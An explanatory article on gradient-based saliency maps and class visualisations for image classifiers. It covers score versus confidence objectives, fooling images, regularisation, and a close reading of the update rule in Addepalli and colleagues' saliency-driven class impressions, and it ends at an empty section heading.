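# Saliency-guided class visualisation: showing the features an image classifier relies on

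## Class scores, saliency maps and class visualisations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cow, camel and horse. Most are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled example pictures rather than from hand-written rules. Testing a classifier on new pictures shows how often it picks the right class, but not which features of the pictures it relies on. A class visualisation is an image meant to show those features. An optimisation procedure creates it by changing the pixels step by step until the network responds strongly to one class.

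Collecting the real photographs that produce the strongest response would be simpler than synthesising a class visualisation. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, that if a photograph of a bird on a branch produces a strong response, the photograph alone does not show whether the bird or the branch caused it. A saliency map addresses the same ambiguity by giving each pixel of one image a number for its importance to a class. Several methods use saliency maps to control what a class visualisation contains. Saliency maps and class visualisations both start from the class score and its gradient.

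### From pixels to a confidence

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) lists the three dimensions of a colour image as height, width and colour channel (red, green and blue). Each number is usually between 0 and 255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore contains 150,528 numbers.

A neural network processes these numbers in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple function to each sum (often replacing negative values with zero) and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. In a convolutional layer, the same small set of weights slides across the whole image, so the activations form grids that keep the rough layout of the picture.

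The last layer produces one number per class, the class score, which the literature also calls the logit. *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023) gives the usual formula. For an image $I$ and a class $c$,

$$S_c(I) = W_c^\top f(I) + b_c,$$

where $f(I)$ is the list of activations in the layer before the last, $W_c$ holds the weights for class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score. To turn the scores into probabilities it applies the softmax function:

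$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

The probability $P_c$ is the classifier's confidence in class $c$. The margin is the score of the target class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a photograph of a cow produces the scores in the top row below, and two altered versions of it produce the scores in the other rows.

| Image | Cow score | Camel score | Horse score | Confidence in cow | Margin of cow |
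|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 1 | 84.4% | 2 |
| Altered so that the rivals fall | 4 | 0 | −1 | 97.6% | 4 |
| Altered so that cow and camel both rise | 6 | 7 | 1 | 26.8% | −1 |

For the original, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the first is 84.4% of their sum. Score and confidence do not always change together. In the middle row, the cow score is unchanged but the confidence is higher. In the bottom row, the cow score is the highest of the three rows, but the classifier chooses camel. Adding 10 to all three scores in any row would change neither the confidence nor the margin, so a class score on its own is of little use for predicting what the classifier will choose.

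### Two uses of one gradient

The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels has one entry for every number in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that number increased slightly and all the others stayed the same. Backpropagation, which is also used for training, computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, put this gradient to two uses. For the saliency map they take a given image $I_0$ and approximate the score near it by a straight-line function:

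$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Where an entry of $w$ is large, a small change to the pixel moves the score a lot. Each pixel has three entries, one per colour channel, and the map keeps the largest of them in size:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| w_{ijk} \right|,$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's row and column and $k$ the colour channel. A pixel with entries of −0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 gets a saliency of 0.8.

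For the class visualisation there is no given image. The procedure searches for one that makes the score high:

$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2.$$

The term on the right penalises large pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Simonyan and colleagues start from an image of zeros, which for their network stands for the average training picture, because they had subtracted that average from all the training data. From there the search is gradient ascent:

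1. Run the current image through the network and read off the class score.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel a small step $\eta$ uphill: $I \leftarrow I + \eta \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - 2\lambda I \right)$.
4. Repeat until the score reaches a target or the steps run out, then add the average picture back in.

Class visualisation keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, the reverse of training. Nguyen and colleagues trace the idea to Erhan, Bengio and others, who called it activation maximisation, and it works for any activation inside the network as well as for a class score. The search finds only a local optimum, where no small change to the image increases the chosen score or activation, and a different starting image can lead to a different picture. The search can also take many steps. In *Class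 Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) ran 8,192 steps for each image when visualising a pathology classifier's tissue and cancer classes.

The relationship between class visualisations and saliency maps is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, $S_c(I) = w^\top I + b$. Its gradient is $w$ for every image. Setting the derivative of the penalised score to zero gives $I^* = w/2\lambda$, so the class visualisation is a picture of the weights, and the saliency map shows their absolute values. Without the penalty, there would be no best image, because scaling up the same pattern would keep raising the score. In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image, and the saliency map no longer matches the class visualisation in this way.

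A saliency map shows where in an image small changes would move the score for a given class. It does not show what about those pixels matters, whether colour, edge or texture, and because it drops the sign of the gradient, it does not separate changes that would raise the score from changes that would lower it. It also measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. In the weighted-sum classifier, a pixel whose value is zero adds nothing to the score, yet the map marks it as strongly as any other pixel with the same weight. Reading the map as a guide to what matters for the decision requires a further assumption, that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) states this assumption explicitly in order to test it.

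Maps of this kind can also fail to distinguish between classes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, observe that pixel-level gradient methods give nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" when a photograph contains both animals. Their alternative, Grad-CAM, produces a coarser saliency map from a late convolutional layer (14 by 14 cells in two common networks). It weights each of the layer's activation grids by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values.

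A class visualisation shows what pattern raises the score for a class, regardless of the photograph. It does not locate that pattern in any real image. As Selvaraju and colleagues note, it describes the model as a whole and does not explain any single prediction. It also has to represent a varied class in one picture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, produced eight different kinds of image that all activate the same "grocery store" output, and found that earlier methods mixed together the colours, parts and scales of such different kinds. The basic procedure has other defects, including noise and repeated objects.

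### Which number to maximise

Simonyan and colleagues chose the class score over the confidence because confidence can rise when the scores of other classes fall, as in the middle row of the table above, and they wanted the optimisation to concentrate on the class in question. They also tried confidence and found the pictures less clear. Thirteen years later, Gustav and colleagues used a quite different type of network and also got their most coherent and recognisable images from the raw score.

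But the case in the bottom row of the table can also occur. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives the example of the hartebeest, an African antelope. An image that maximises the hartebeest score is likely to raise the impala score strongly too, because the animals look alike, and hartebeest is not guaranteed to have the highest score. Such an image may leave out the features peculiar to the hartebeest. Nguyen and colleagues propose maximising the softmax output or its logarithm instead.

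The algebra shows what that changes. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial I} = P_c (1 - P_c) \left[ \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial I} \right], \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\exp S_k}{\sum_{j \neq c} \exp S_j}.$$

The bracketed term is the gradient of the target's score minus a weighted average of the rivals' gradients, with the strongest rival given the most weight. For the original cow photograph, camel has a weight of 0.73 and horse 0.27. Anything that raises all the scores equally cancels out. If one rival dominates, the bracketed term is close to the gradient of the margin.

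Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, checked that the difference matters in practice. They repeated an experiment that changes the pixels of photographs along different gradients, by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, using nine networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Steps along the gradient of the target's own score raised that score, while steps along the gradient of the margin, or along the weighted difference in the bracket, raised the confidence in the target and the share of images classified correctly. The raw score is therefore the better choice for a recognisable picture, according to the two groups that compared the options, and the margin or the confidence is the better guide to what makes a network choose one class over another.

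### Object, background and what decides

Writers on this subject often merge two distinctions. The first is between the foreground and background of an image. The background is everything outside the object the class is named after, whether or not the classifier uses it. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) define both parts of an image $I$ with a mask $m$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The foreground is $I \odot m$ and the background is $I \odot (1 - m)$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Anyone who can recognise a cow can draw its mask without knowing anything about the classifier.

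A discriminative feature is one whose presence changes which class the classifier predicts. Reliance is the extent to which changing a feature changes the classifier's output. If painting over the cow's horns lowers the cow score from 4 to 3, confidence falls from 84% to 67%, but the classifier still predicts cow. It relies on the horns somewhat, but they are not discriminative in that photograph. Whether a feature is discriminative also depends on the other classes. For example, having four legs helps distinguish a cow from a goldfish but does little to distinguish it from a camel.

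Background features can be discriminative when they differ between classes. If most training pictures of cows show grass and most pictures of camels show sand, the ground separates the two classes very well, and it may be easier to learn than the shape of the animal. Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues (2020), in *Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, conflate being background with being non-discriminative when they call background features "clearly not discriminative" because many classes may share them. Whether a network has learned to use the background depends on the network. Birchfield shows this with two networks of the same design that tell cats from cars, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs in which every car picture had a small white square in the corner. Adding the square to the test pictures lowers the first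 network's accuracy slightly, from 86.5% to 83.5%, but raises the second's from 63% to 98%, so this background feature is discriminative only for the second network.

A saliency map may cover only the most discriminative part of an object, because the classifier may not use the rest. When Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to locate objects, they therefore extended the marked region to neighbouring areas of similar colour before drawing a bounding box.

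Together, the two distinctions give four cases, and two datasets supply an example of each. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) added mild noise to chosen regions of photographs and measured how much a standard network's accuracy fell. The table uses the class "drake", a male duck, on which the network is right 95.4% of the time without noise. Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, in which each image stacks two blocks in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 that identifies the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes.

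| | Decides the classifier's choice | Does not decide it |
|---|---|---|
| **Part of the object** | The handwritten digit in BlockMNIST, the only part that differs between the classes (Shah and colleagues) | The duck's head: noise on it costs at most 4.6% of accuracy (Singla and Feizi) |
| **Background** | The water around the duck: noise on it costs at least 41.5% (Singla and Feizi) | The square pattern in BlockMNIST: blanking it out leaves almost every prediction unchanged (Shah and colleagues) |

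The duck's head fits its cell only approximately, because mild noise leaves the head recognisable and the loss, though small, is not zero. The contrast with the water is still large enough to support the point. *UNBOX* (2026) reports a similar case using a different method, which describes classes in words using only a classifier's output probabilities. It finds a "daisy" class that responds more to the surrounding vegetation than to the form of the flower.

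Anyone who judges a class visualisation must therefore ask separately whether the image looks like the class and whether the classifier uses the features shown. For the network that Singla and Feizi tested, a good picture of a duck's head would look like the class but mislead viewers about which features the network uses. A picture of rippling water would show a feature the network does use, though it wouldn't look like a duck.

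People can judge whether a class visualisation resembles its class by looking at it. Gustav and colleagues had four pathologists label real tissue scans and class visualisations of the same nine tissue types, then measured how far they agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.75 on the scans and 0.31 on the visualisations. The researchers caution that the images are not faithful reconstructions of how the network decides, and higher agreement among pathologists would not change that. Testing whether the classifier uses a feature requires changing that feature and checking whether the output changes.

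## What maximising a class score alone produces

Gradient ascent on a class score alone tends to produce noise that is unrecognisable as the class. Constraining the image suppresses much of the noise, and recognisable objects appear. But the objects often repeat across the picture, and they come with background and other context. The usual constraints do little to prevent this, because gradient ascent still favours any feature that raises the class score, including features that raise other classes' scores just as much.

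### Confident and unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave an early demonstration in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They searched for images that would maximise a network's confidence in a class, and had hoped that the results would be recognisable. They used two networks, LeNet, which classified handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which classified ImageNet photographs. Most of the searches used an evolutionary algorithm instead of the gradient. The algorithm keeps the best image so far for each class, randomly changes one of these images and runs the result through the network. If the new image gets a higher confidence for any class than that class's current best, it replaces that image.

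The researchers encoded images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel's values change independently, so the images look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small separate network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetrical and repeated patterns. For the digits, median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations with either encoding, and the images looked nothing like handwritten digits. For ImageNet, the directly encoded images reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although those for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99% or more. The indirectly encoded images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent on the confidence also produced images classified with 99.99% confidence, most of them unrecognisable.

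Newer networks have the same weakness. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 (a deeper convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches). The table gives the median confidence the searches reached with the original settings and with a larger budget of 50,000 trial images per class.

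| Network | Patterns, original settings | Patterns, larger budget | Static, original settings | Static, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 99.2% | 25.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 81.8% | 28.7% | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 92.4% | 95.1% | 99.5% |

Static that got AlexNet to 26% got the transformer to 95%, so better accuracy on photographs has brought no general protection.

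Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier learns to separate classes from one another, which divides the space of all possible images into a region for each class. A class's region may be far larger than the part real photographs occupy, so an image deep inside it can get high confidence while resembling no photograph. When they retrained AlexNet with the patterned images as an extra class, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but 15 rounds of the same retraining did not protect LeNet.

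The patterned images contained features of their classes. The starfish image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the baseball image had red stitching on white. The search only had to produce features that distinguish the class from others, not everything typical of it. An unrecognisable image can therefore still show something the network relies on, though viewers would struggle to name that feature without already knowing the class.

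### Class impressions and the usual constraints

Unconstrained ascent on activations, or on outputs other than confidence, has a similar problem. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that noise and fine patterns dominate the result even with a carefully tuned step size. It traces part of the noise to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, because these layers put checkerboard patterns into the gradient.

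The baseline that Addepalli and colleagues set out to improve on is the class impression, which Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, devised as a stand-in for training photographs they did not have. They wanted images that the network would classify as confidently as real ones, whether or not they looked natural. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fill an image of 224 by 224 pixels with random values between 0 and 255.
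2. Pick a stopping confidence at random between 55% and 99%.
3. Rotate the image at random by up to 5 degrees, rescale it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.025, jitter its colours, crop it and add noise of up to 10 units.
4. Compute the gradient of the class score and move the pixels uphill.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the confidence reaches the value from step 2.

The confidence only determines when to stop, and varying the stopping point gives a mix of easy and difficult examples. Starting from different noise produces a different image, and Mopuri and colleagues made ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

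The random changes in step 3 are the main defence against noise. In effect they replace the score of one image with an average over many slightly altered versions:

$$\max_I \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ S_c(\tau(I)) \right],$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. A noise pattern that raises the score only when every pixel is exactly in place loses its effect once the image shifts or turns, so the ascent favours patterns that survive such changes. Olah and colleagues found even small transformations very effective.

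A total variation penalty attacks noise directly, by charging for every difference between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(I) = \sum_{i,j} \left| I_{i+1,j} - I_{i,j} \right| + \left| I_{i,j+1} - I_{i,j} \right|.$$

The penalty is 30 for a row of pixels with the values 0, 10, 0, 10 but only 10 for 0, 0, 10, 10, so it discourages speckle more than a single clean edge. When Addepalli and colleagues added this penalty to class impressions of the tench, a freshwater fish, the texture came closer to that of a real fish and the eye stood out more. They argue that smoothing the finished image would have destroyed such detail, whereas the penalty preserves edges that help the score. Olah and colleagues object that penalties of this kind discourage real edges along with noise. Both observations can hold, because an edge survives if it adds more to the score than to the penalty, while fine detail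 that adds little to the score disappears whether or not it is real.

A Fourier parameterisation keeps the same objective but represents the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. Gradient ascent then adjusts the strength of each wave instead of the value of each pixel. Scaling the waves so that the broad ones change faster lets large shapes form before fine noise does. The possible images and the maxima are unchanged, but the search may end at a different maximum. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the technique only speeds up the search or also steers it away from noise.

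These techniques are often not enough on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) averaged the frequency spectra of Fourier-based visualisations of all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer. The images had much more energy at high frequencies than photographs do, while visualisations from older networks such as VGG did not. The experiments also showed a trade-off between high class scores and plausible images.

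Transformations make the image stable under small changes, total variation makes it smooth, and the Fourier technique affects the order in which coarse and fine structure develops. None of them uses the score of any other class. Gently rippling water would therefore stay in the image even if it raised the scores of twenty kinds of fish equally, while the same techniques might suppress a fine pattern of scales found in only one species.

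Stronger constraints do not solve this either. Some methods search only among images that a separate generative model trained on photographs can produce. These methods give the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the classifier and what came from the generator. A generator trained on photographs of fish may add water whether or not the classifier uses it.

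### Repeated objects

Even a smooth, stable image can contain the same object several times. Addepalli and colleagues' class impression of the Madagascar cat, ImageNet's name for the ring-tailed lemur, showed two animals after 100 iterations, three after 200 and four after 500. They point out that a score can rise because the features in a small group of pixels become stronger or because more pixels come to carry those features. The lemur images showed both.

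Nguyen and colleagues had described the same mechanism in their 2016 work on multifaceted visualisation. In their example, a step towards a higher ostrich score both intensifies the ostriches already in the image and draws fragments of new ones. The gradient combines the two changes, so gradient ascent cannot make one without the other. Pixel values are also limited, so once a head is as vivid as they allow, adding a second head may be the easiest way left to raise the score.

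Some direct evidence suggests that repeated copies of a feature add to a network's confidence. Many of the patterned images from the 2014 experiments repeated one element, and Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. In many images the confidence dropped slightly. They conclude that the networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects, since otherwise an image with many pairs of fox ears ought to get a lower confidence than an image with one pair. If most of the confidence remains after several copies are removed, the number of copies in a class visualisation is a poor guide to what the network relies on. For example, a visualisation containing four lemurs doesn't show that the network relies on lemurs appearing in groups.

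The 2016 work also introduced a remedy, centre-biased regularisation. It starts with heavy smoothing, which tends to produce one blurred object in the middle. It then sharpens the image, with more steps for the central pixels than for the edges. The results had far fewer duplicates, but Nguyen and colleagues do not guarantee a single object. The method also fixes in advance where the important content will be, so anything near the edge develops less, even if it would have added a lot to the score.

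### Background and context

The best-known example of unwanted context comes from *Inceptionism*, a Google Research post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They started from noise and optimised the image for the class "dumbbell", while requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated as they are in photographs. They got pictures of dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggest that the training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and treat the pictures as a sign that the network had not isolated the object itself.

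The pictures are good evidence that arms helped to raise the network's score for the dumbbell class. They don't show whether the network would fail to recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor, or whether arms help it distinguish dumbbells from other classes. ImageNet also has a class for barbells, which people lift with their arms too.

Context can even dominate the image. In the 2016 work, Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "grocery store" score from several starting points, each an average of similar training photographs. Two of the results showed produce, and the network classified them as "custard apple" and "fig" ahead of "grocery store". This content came partly from the starting images, but maximising the grocery-store score did nothing to keep the fruit classes from scoring higher.

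Addepalli and colleagues criticise class impressions for mixing background with foreground, but the problem extends to the object itself. Its features can also raise the scores of rival classes, and score ascent still adds them.

### Score, confidence or margin

A small example makes this concrete. A classifier has two classes, tench and shark, and responds to two features, the amount of fin $f$ and the amount of water $w$ in the image:

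$$S_{\text{tench}} = 3f + 2w, \qquad S_{\text{shark}} = f + 2w.$$

One more unit of fin adds 3 to the tench score, and one more unit of water adds 2. Ascent on the tench score therefore increases both, and the finished picture shows a fish in water. The margin between the two class scores is $(3f + 2w) - (f + 2w) = 2f$, which does not depend on water.

| Image | Tench score | Shark score | Margin of tench | Confidence in tench |
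|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Water only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Fin only | 3 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Fin and water | 5 | 3 | 2 | 88% |

In the bottom row, water supplies two-fifths of the tench score, but removing it changes neither the classifier's confidence nor its choice. The fin also contributes to both classes, adding 3 points to tench and 1 to shark.

Whether water matters depends on the rival classes. If we add a class "fox" whose score is always 0, all three scores are equal in a blank image, and the softmax gradient weights shark and fox at one half each. Its bracketed term is then $3 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 2.5$ for fin and $2 - 1 = 1$ for water, because water helps to rule out fox. In an image with one unit of each feature, shark has 95% of the weight and the term for water falls to 0.09. The margin depends only on the strongest rival, so water has no effect on it when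 that rival is shark.

Subtracting the average score of all rivals works much less well when there are many classes. *DiffGradCAM* (2025), which computes saliency maps from score differences, offers the average, the maximum and a smoothed maximum of the rivals' scores, and recommends the average when no single rival dominates. But if only tench and shark out of 1,000 classes respond to water, a unit of water raises the rivals' average score by only 2/999, so subtracting it leaves nearly all the water in the picture. In practice, Eriksson and colleagues found that maps that subtracted the average were almost identical to maps from the raw score.

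Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turn the point into a general argument. Take any function $g$ of the image and add it to every class score:

$$\tilde{S}_k(I) = S_k(I) + g(I) \quad \text{for every class } k.$$

When $g(I)$ is added to every class score, the factor $\exp g(I)$ cancels in the softmax, so the confidences, margins and training loss stay the same for every image. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of $g$. With $g = -2w$, the scores of the fish classifier become $3f$ and $f$, and the tench visualisation no longer shows water. With $g = 10w$, they become $3f + 12w$ and $f + 12w$, and the visualisation is mostly water. All these classifiers make identical predictions, so a visualisation that differs between them cannot show how they decide.

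Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a case with a real network, VGG19. They added ten times the summed activations in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer to every class score, which left the outputs unchanged. Grad-CAM maps computed from the class score moved to the top-left corner, whether the class was a football or a maze, while maps computed from the confidence did not change. The experiment tested saliency maps, but score ascent uses gradients of the same scores, so maximising a class score in the altered network would also tend to fill that corner of a class visualisation.

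One can object that these additions are artificial and that ordinary networks do produce recognisable pictures. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret interpret the class score as an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical an image is of its class, and propose that ordinary training happens to bring this measure close to the real distribution of images. In their experiments, training a network to match the distribution more closely gave clearer and more informative gradients, and worsening the match had the opposite effect. On this reading, score ascent finds an image that the network treats as highly typical of its class. Water belongs in a typical picture of a tench, so it belongs in the visualisation, but its presence may reveal little about how the network tells a tench from a shark.

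Evidence from bird photographs supports using the confidence for that purpose. Eriksson and colleagues chose images in which a network gave its second choice of species more than 10% confidence. They blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favouring the second choice. Before blurring, the second choice held an average of 29% of the top two species' combined confidence. That share rose to 46% when the map came from the class score and to 76% when it came from the confidence. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives the algebraic reason. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its map from the confidence is a weighted sum of the differences between the target's score map and each rival's.

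Like confidence, the margin can rise because the scores of other classes fall, which is why Simonyan and colleagues chose not to maximise confidence. Suppose pondweed lowers the shark score by 4 per unit and leaves the tench score unchanged. The margin becomes $2f + 4p$, where $p$ is the amount of pondweed, and ascent on the margin or the confidence adds pondweed twice as fast as fin. Pondweed helps distinguish the two classes here, but it contributes nothing to the tench score, so the picture would mislead a viewer who took it as a portrait of a tench.

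Mopuri and colleagues also chose the score, because maximising the confidence often failed to raise the target's own score and gave poor images. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) makes the same choice for much the same reason. Olah and colleagues also prefer the images produced by maximising the score, but they doubt the usual explanation and suggest that the softmax may be harder to optimise. The gradient of the confidence includes the factor $P_c(1 - P_c)$, which is about 0.001 when the network spreads its confidence evenly over 1,000 classes. Taking logarithms removes most of that problem, but Olah and colleagues got no better results from a remedy of this kind, so tiny gradients are probably not the full explanation. Addepalli and colleagues still maximised the raw score but adjusted how fast each pixel's value changes.

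## Using a saliency map to steer the pixel updates

Saliency-driven Class Impressions, the method that Addepalli and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses a saliency map to give each pixel its own step size. Pixels with larger gradients change faster, which is meant to let the most important features develop before weaker ones, such as background, appear. A second stage regrows the picture outwards from its most important spot, to get one object instead of several.

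Other researchers had already changed the update instead of the objective. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, followed every uphill step with an operator $r$ that makes the image slightly more regular. For a class score, the update is

$$I \leftarrow r\left(I + \eta \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right).$$

Their operators shrink all the pixel values, blur the image or clip pixels with small norm. They point out that operators allow more than penalties do, because an operator need not be the gradient of any penalty. Addepalli and colleagues also change the update, but they do so by rescaling the uphill step.

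### The procedure

All the experiments used VGG-F, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and images of 224 by 224 pixels. The first run produces a draft and the second regrows it:

1. Start from the average training image and add noise, drawn independently for each pixel from the range 0 to 255.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score and move the pixels uphill, multiplying each pixel's step by its entry in a learning-rate map. The map starts out uniform.
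3. Take a separate step that lowers the total variation, either at every iteration or at every second one.
4. Apply the random rotation, rescaling, colour jitter and cropping used for ordinary class impressions.
5. Update the learning-rate map with the new gradient, for use in the next iteration.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 500 iterations.
7. Find the circle in which the final map has the largest total, ignoring signs.
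8. Develop the image again with the map set to zero outside a circle centred on that spot. The radius grows steadily from 1 to 150 pixels over 150 iterations and then stays the same.

The objective throughout is the class score minus a total variation penalty, $S_c(I) - \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(I)$. Addepalli and colleagues give no value for $\lambda_1$. In their 2016 work on multifaceted visualisation, Nguyen and colleagues smoothed the image separately after each uphill step, running 100 iterations of a solver to find a smoother image close to the current one. This produced slightly better pictures than including the penalty in the objective.

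The learning-rate map comes from a running sum of gradients. Let $g_i$ be the gradient at iteration $i$ and $\hat g_i = g_i / \lVert g_i \rVert$ the same gradient scaled to length 1, so that only its pattern counts. Then

$$G_i = i \, G_{i-1} + c_i \, \hat g_i, \qquad M_i = \frac{G_i}{\lVert G_i \rVert}, \qquad c_i = \begin{cases} 4i/150 & \text{if } i < 150, \\ 4 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

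The map $M_{i-1}$ sets the learning rates for iteration $i$:

$$I \leftarrow I + \eta \, M_{i-1} \odot g_i.$$

The weight $c_i$ rises from almost zero to 4 over the first 150 iterations, presumably because early gradients come from an image that is still mostly noise. Addepalli and colleagues don't mention an overall step size $\eta$, but anyone who reimplements the method will probably need one, because scaling the map to length 1 makes its entries very small. In a uniform map of 150,528 numbers, each entry is about 1/388.

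Addepalli and colleagues considered a more direct remedy for repeated objects, a penalty on the number of pixels that contribute to the class score. This would push the ascent to strengthen the features it already had instead of recruiting more pixels. But the penalty needs a threshold for how large a pixel's gradient must be to count as contributing. No single threshold suits every image, because the size of the gradients and the number of contributing pixels both depend on the object's scale and texture. A close-up of fur may have moderate gradients over half the picture, while a distant tower may have a few large ones in a thin strip. The count also changes in jumps as pixels cross the threshold, so it provides no useful gradient for the ascent. The learning-rate map avoids the threshold by giving every pixel a learning rate proportional to its accumulated gradient. It adds little computation,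 since the ascent needs those gradients anyway.

### Two readings of the update rule

The formula for $G_i$ causes trouble when read literally, because it multiplies the whole previous sum by $i$ at every step. Starting from zero, the first three sums are

$$G_1 = c_1 \hat g_1, \qquad G_2 = 2 c_1 \hat g_1 + c_2 \hat g_2, \qquad G_3 = 6 c_1 \hat g_1 + 3 c_2 \hat g_2 + c_3 \hat g_3.$$

After $n$ steps the gradient from step $k$ carries the factor $c_k \, n!/k!$. During the ramp $c_k$ is proportional to $k$, so the relative weight of step $k$ is $k/k! = 1/(k-1)!$. The first five of the 500 steps therefore have 36.8%, 36.8%, 18.4%, 6.1% and 1.5% of the total weight, or 99.6% together. The map's pattern would be fixed almost at once by the first few gradients, computed when the image was nearly pure noise. The ramp, which is supposed to play down these early gradients, would have almost no effect.

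Starting the sum from the uniform map instead of zero doesn't help. If that map has length 1, it keeps a relative weight of 1, while all the gradients together reach only $\tfrac{4}{150} e \approx 0.07$. The learning rates would stay almost equal, so the method would be close to plain gradient ascent.

The size of the sum is also a practical reason to doubt the literal reading. The sum grows roughly like $n!$, and 500! has 1,135 digits. The single-precision numbers common in neural-network software have a maximum of about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, which the sum would exceed before step 40. Code that ran for 500 iterations must therefore have rescaled the sum or used a different formula.

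A more plausible version puts the normalised map back into the sum:

$$G_i = i \, M_{i-1} + c_i \, \hat g_i.$$

The factor $i$ now makes the sum resemble a running average in which the past counts $i$ times and the newest gradient up to four times. During the ramp, each new gradient has a weight of 4/150, or 2.7%, relative to the old map. Afterwards the weight is $4/i$, which falls to 0.8% by iteration 500. If successive gradients have similar patterns, the map replaces half of its content in about 26 iterations during the ramp. By iteration 500, less than 1% of it dates from before iteration 150. The map therefore keeps up with the image as it develops, which suits the stated aim much better. But Addepalli and colleagues print the formula without the renormalisation and do not say which version they ran.

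They also don't specify how to handle signs. Suppose the gradient of a pixel is −0.5 at every step, so the pixel must become darker to raise the score. Its map entry is then also negative, and the product of the two is positive, so the pixel becomes brighter and the score falls. The update must therefore take the absolute values of the map before multiplying it by the gradient. The formula for choosing the circle itself takes absolute values, which suggests that the stored map has signs.

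It also matters whether the absolute value is taken before or after the gradients are added up. If a pixel's gradient alternates between +0.5 and −0.5, the signed values add up to about zero and the pixel hardly changes, but adding the absolute values gives it a high rate. Taking the absolute value last therefore favours pixels whose gradient mostly keeps the same sign, while taking it first favours any pixel to which the score is sensitive.

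Readers could answer these questions by checking the code, but none seems to have been released. R. Venkatesh Babu, one of the method's inventors, leads a group at the Indian Institute of Science. The group's publication list links to code for many papers, but the entry for this one links only to the paper. *Explaining model's visual explanations from its decision* (Tamboli, 2021), a short overview by another of the inventors, provides a notebook for Grad-CAM but none for class impressions.

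### Strong features and discriminative features

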